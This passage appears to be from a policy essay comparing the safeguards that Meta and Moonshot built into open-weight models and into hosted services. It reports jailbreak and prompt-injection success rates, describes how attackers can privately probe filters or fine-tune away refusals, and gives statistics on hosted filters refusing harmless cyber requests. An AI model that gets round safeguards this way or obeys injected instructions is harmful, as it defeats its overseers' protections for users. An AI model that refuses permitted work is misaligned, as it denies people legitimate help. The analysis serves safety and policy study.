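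A company can also have a good reason to keep a safety feature secret. Meta explains in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, that it doesn't describe all of its safeguards because doing so would weaken them. If a filter is hidden, attackers have to test it where the company can see them, but with their own copy they can privately try thousands of phrasings until one gets through, with no risk of losing an account.

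Outsiders can't check a hidden filter, so a company can use secrecy to conceal a weak one. Security engineers usually want a system to be safe even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. But a filter that has learned to recognise dangerous requests has no key, and anyone with a copy can find its mistakes. The risk of concealment is therefore a better reason to let independent testers examine the filter in private than to publish it.

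Filters can also make a model less pleasant to use. If a developer packaged strict filters with its open weights, reviewers might prefer a rival's model without them.

### Where Muse's safeguards are

Meta's April report covers Muse Spark as used in Meta AI, the company's chat assistant. The report follows Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a set of rules for judging catastrophic risks. Under these rules, a deployment is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to one of several scenarios, for instance by helping a small group with modest skills succeed at complex biological work. Meta couldn't rule this out for Muse Spark in chemistry and biology, so it rated the model high risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

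The table lists the safeguards Meta describes for Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. The entry on filtering training data comes from a separate Meta post about Muse Spark, and the Glimmer entries come from the model card that arpecious copied.

| Safeguard | Described for | Where it is | What a fork would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Muse Spark | In the weights | The effect, but not the filter |
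| Training to refuse harmful requests | All three | In the weights | The refusals, until later training weakens them |
| Additional safety training | Muse Spark Open | In the weights | The same |
| Training to protect personal data | Glimmer | In the weights | The same |
| Training to resist prompt injection | Glimmer | In the weights | The same |
| Llama Guard and related tools | Any model | Released separately | The tools, if the host runs them |
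| Filters used in safety tests | Glimmer | Not among the released files | Unclear |
| Instructions and filters in Meta AI | Muse Spark | In the service | Nothing |
| Deterring persistent misuse | Muse Spark | In the service | Nothing |
| Tracking users' long-term behaviour | Muse Spark | In the service | Nothing |
| Programs that look for cyber misuse | Muse Spark | In the service | Nothing |
| Monitoring live traffic for faults | Muse Spark | In the service | Nothing |
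| Controls on who can copy the weights | Muse Spark | Inside Meta | Nothing, since publication ends them |

Most of the safeguards in the service cannot be released as files. Tracking a user's behaviour over months, for example, requires accounts, records and somebody to decide what to do about suspicious accounts. The filters, however, are programs that Meta could publish if it wanted to.

### How much the service added

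If most of Muse Spark's good behaviour came from the service, the weights alone would be much less safe. Meta tested both the bare model and the complete assistant in a few areas, with mixed results. Meta AI had a fast mode, Instant, and a slower one, Thinking.

| Measure | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI, Instant | Meta AI, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cyber questions refused | 11.0% | 30.3% | 17.6% |
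| Harmless cyber tasks for agents refused | 4.3% | 34.7% | 27.2% |
| Other harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 8.0% | 5.1% | Not given |
| Sycophantic answers | 62.9% | Not given | 50.1% |

Attackers seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% of the time against Meta AI. The service stopped very few additional attacks in that test, but it refused far more harmless cyber requests. A fork's users would lose little by going without these filters, and might prefer it.

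That test counts successful attacks, though, so it misses much of the value of monitoring. A company that closes an attacker's account after ten attempts can prevent many more. Meta also used a program that adapted its attack over several turns of conversation to get answers that broke Meta's general content policy. This worked on the bare model 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Such an attack takes persistence, which a company can detect if it hosts the model but not if the attacker runs a downloaded copy.

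For chemistry and biology, where the model was most dangerous, Meta measured refusals on the complete assistant. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, and 99.4% of those in Meta's own set on chemical weapons. It isn't clear how much the weights contributed to these refusals. The high-risk rating doesn't show this either, because Meta ran the main capability tests on a version with no safety training.

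The comparison with other companies' models also slightly favors Meta AI. Meta tested its own finished product, but it tested GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini through their developer APIs, which leave out any extra protections those companies add to their own apps. The same difference could partly explain why Kimi K2.5 refused only 21.2% of the BioTIER prompts and DeepSeek-R1 only 13.3%.

Some safety fixes may also exist only in Meta's hosted service. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks before launch, and Meta reports that it patched most of them "in Meta AI". Someone running later Muse weights at home might have those fixes if Meta retrained the model, but not if it added a filter to the service.

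### Muse Glimmer and the missing guard model

Meta made Glimmer safer to release partly by making it less capable. Glimmer did worse than Muse Spark on every biology and chemistry test that Meta reports for both, and Meta rated Glimmer's biological and chemical risk as moderate or lower. Meta decided to give away a small model and sell a large one for commercial reasons, but caution would have led to the same choice.

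Meta gave Glimmer fairly extensive safety training. It first trained the model on examples of correct behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to penalise policy violations and reward helpful answers to legitimate requests. It also used invented examples to train the model to recognise sensitive personal data and share as little of it as possible. This training suits a model that will run on someone's laptop with access to their files and no company monitoring it.

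Meta never identifies the filters it used when it tested Glimmer. The model card refers only to "those safeguards". That sentence closely follows one in Meta's card for Llama 3.1 that named Llama Guard 3, so somebody may have adapted the old text and removed the name. A user who wants to reproduce the set-up Meta tested can't tell whether the filter was a version of Llama Guard, which anyone can download, or something internal.

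Meta released Glimmer's full weights, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a drafter, a small companion model that helps Glimmer generate text faster. It did not release a guard model. In the model card, Meta recommends adding guardrails but leaves the choice to the user.

Meta could have fit a small guard model in memory alongside Glimmer. The smallest version of Glimmer takes up about 17 gigabytes, and Meta designed it for a graphics card with 24. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, so it would need roughly another 6 gigabytes even after similar compression, leaving almost nothing for the conversation, the image encoder or the drafter. But Meta has made much smaller guards, including a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, and it made room for the drafter, which speeds up the model.

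Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports a test in which prompt-injection attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% against Qwen3.6-27B. Glimmer is about average for open models of its size, so there is no sign that Meta deliberately made it weak. But an assistant that obeys more than a quarter of the hidden instructions in such a test needs further protection before it has access to a user's email.

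### What protected the Muse Spark Open weights

Muse Spark Open needed better safeguards than Glimmer because it is a later version of the model that Meta had rated high risk. Its main protection was the extra safety training that Meta announced. The licence also forbids some uses, but that won't deter people planning an attack.

The April assessment wasn't enough for the open version, because Meta had not fully assessed two risks that publishing the weights made urgent. It had left out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model to be dangerous, because users didn't have the weights at that point. It had also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group develop a new biological weapon, because it considered that less relevant to a chat assistant.

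In April Meta promised a further report for any version or use with substantially different risks. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* followed in July, the month the company began selling access. In October Meta published the weights with detailed results in the model card, and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Publishing the report first would have been better, because Meta can't withdraw the weights if reviewers find a flaw in its reasoning.

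The October evaluation also used a different framework, Meta's Superintelligence Scaling Framework, while the April one used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meeting the new framework's release thresholds isn't necessarily equivalent to a "moderate or lower" rating under the old one.

Meta could defend the release by pointing to what was already available. In April it tested the version of Muse Spark without safety training on tasks that attackers normally struggle with. The model gave answers that were at least possibly useful to an attacker on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about carrying out an attack. An open-weight model that Meta doesn't name did so on 8, 9 and 12. The Glimmer card also allows a rough comparison with Kimi K3, whose weights were released in July.

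| Test, % correct | Muse Spark, April | Kimi K3 | Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| Dangerous biology (WMDP) | 88.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Dangerous chemistry (WMDP) | 85.6 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 |

K3 did better than the April version of Muse Spark on three of the tests and worse on the other three. If Muse Spark 1.2 was little better at biology than the April version, releasing its weights added little to what a determined person could already download. This is a stronger defence of the release than the extra refusals. However, version 1.2 may be more capable than the April version, and if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

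It also matters because the refusals may not last. PyTorch's release notes describe ready-made support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and for reinforcement learning, so anyone with enough computing power can start changing its behaviour. For Glimmer, Hugging Face lists a single 80-gigabyte chip as the practical minimum for the less demanding kind of fine-tuning. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo most of a model's refusals, and someone trying to remove them would probably remove at least as many.

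The same tools let a fork's maintainers strengthen the refusals, though Glimmer's released files include none of Meta's safety examples.

### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used a safeguard that is harder to undo. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of the test it failed.

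A fork of a model that never learned hacking techniques would lack them too. Fine-tuning the fork on tax forms can weaken its refusals, but it won't teach it those techniques. To do that, someone would have to collect attack material and train the model on it, which takes more work than removing refusals.

The effect was still modest. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so people who downloaded K3.1 Pro got a model that was much better at hacking, despite the safeguard. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and fault-finding, and a developer can't remove those skills from a coding model without ruining it. Dangerous biology depends more on specialised knowledge that is less useful for other tasks, so the method may work better there. The safeguard also hinders defenders, because a security team that uses the model to test its own network gets the weaker version too.

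Moonshot's choice is useful evidence about motives because it accepted a lower score on a test that customers can compare, which is a real, if small, commercial sacrifice. Moonshot may have hoped to reassure the American cloud companies that it wants as paying hosts, but it still published a flagship model with the protection built in. It released the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the launch, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An open-core company could instead publish the filtered model and sell the full-strength one to approved security firms, so that the filter would protect the public and give customers a reason to pay.

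### How developers design and release guard models

A guard model is the main safeguard that a developer can release separately from a model's weights. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard do roughly the same job in different ways.

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 20 billion or 120 billion |
| Made from | Llama 4 | gpt-oss |
| Can check | Text and images | Text |
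| Rules | 14 hazard categories learned in training | A written policy that the host supplies |
| Result | Safe or unsafe, with the categories | A decision, with the reasoning behind it |
| Licence | Llama 4 licence | Apache 2.0 |

Llama Guard suits a host that accepts Meta's categories and wants quick answers. gpt-oss-safeguard is slower because it reasons about each message, but it suits a host whose rules change often.

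Fine-tuning the main model doesn't damage the guard, because the guard's weights are separate. A guard is therefore useful alongside a derivative whose refusals might have weakened, but only if whoever runs the derivative also runs the guard. It protects a school's pupils from bad answers or a company from its own customers, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads the main model to misuse it. Elasticsearch had a similar problem when its security features were free but switched off by default, although administrators who carelessly left them off still wanted their data to be safe.

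OpenAI's release is also a good example of open core. When it published the pair, OpenAI explained that it used a similar tool internally, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still be more accurate. It gave away the flexible tool, but a company with a large service is much better placed to collect the labelled examples. Those examples would also be sensitive to publish, because many would contain users' messages or descriptions of real abuse.

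### Strategy or technical limits

If a safeguard would work on anyone's computer and gives attackers no real help, keeping it behind a paywall is good evidence of commercial strategy. Elastic, for example, charged for login through a staff directory. Amazon gave the same feature away with no obvious harm to anyone, so Elastic's reason for charging was almost certainly money.

Meta's missing safeguards mostly don't fit that description. Monitoring can't work without a service, and Meta has a reasonable argument for keeping its filters secret. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be open, which is evidence against the idea that it makes its public models less safe on purpose. The clearest commercial restriction is on ability. Meta kept Muse Wonder, its strongest model, to itself, though Kitson reports that Wang gave both security and performance as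 reasons.

A few omissions are harder to excuse. Meta built test sets to measure Glimmer's safety in common applications, but its card advises developers to build their own. Caution is justified for prompts that break the model's defences, but a test for needless refusals consists of harmless questions, and publishing those would help a fork's maintainers without giving attackers much they could use. The same goes for examples that teach a model to protect personal data. Meta doesn't appear to sell any of this, so neglect is a likelier explanation than strategy. Preparing data for publication takes time and legal work, and releasing it wouldn't attract customers to the model.

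Meta could also extend some of its service's safeguards to other companies that host Muse Spark Open. Baseten, Fireworks AI, Together AI and several others offered the model from the first day, and the larger hosting companies need a separate agreement with Meta. Meta could use those agreements to require a guard model, abuse monitoring and a way to report new jailbreaks, but it hasn't announced any such conditions. Such conditions would also bind large companies that host a fork, since the licence covers modified versions, but not someone who runs the model at home on two Mac Studios, a use Meta advertises.
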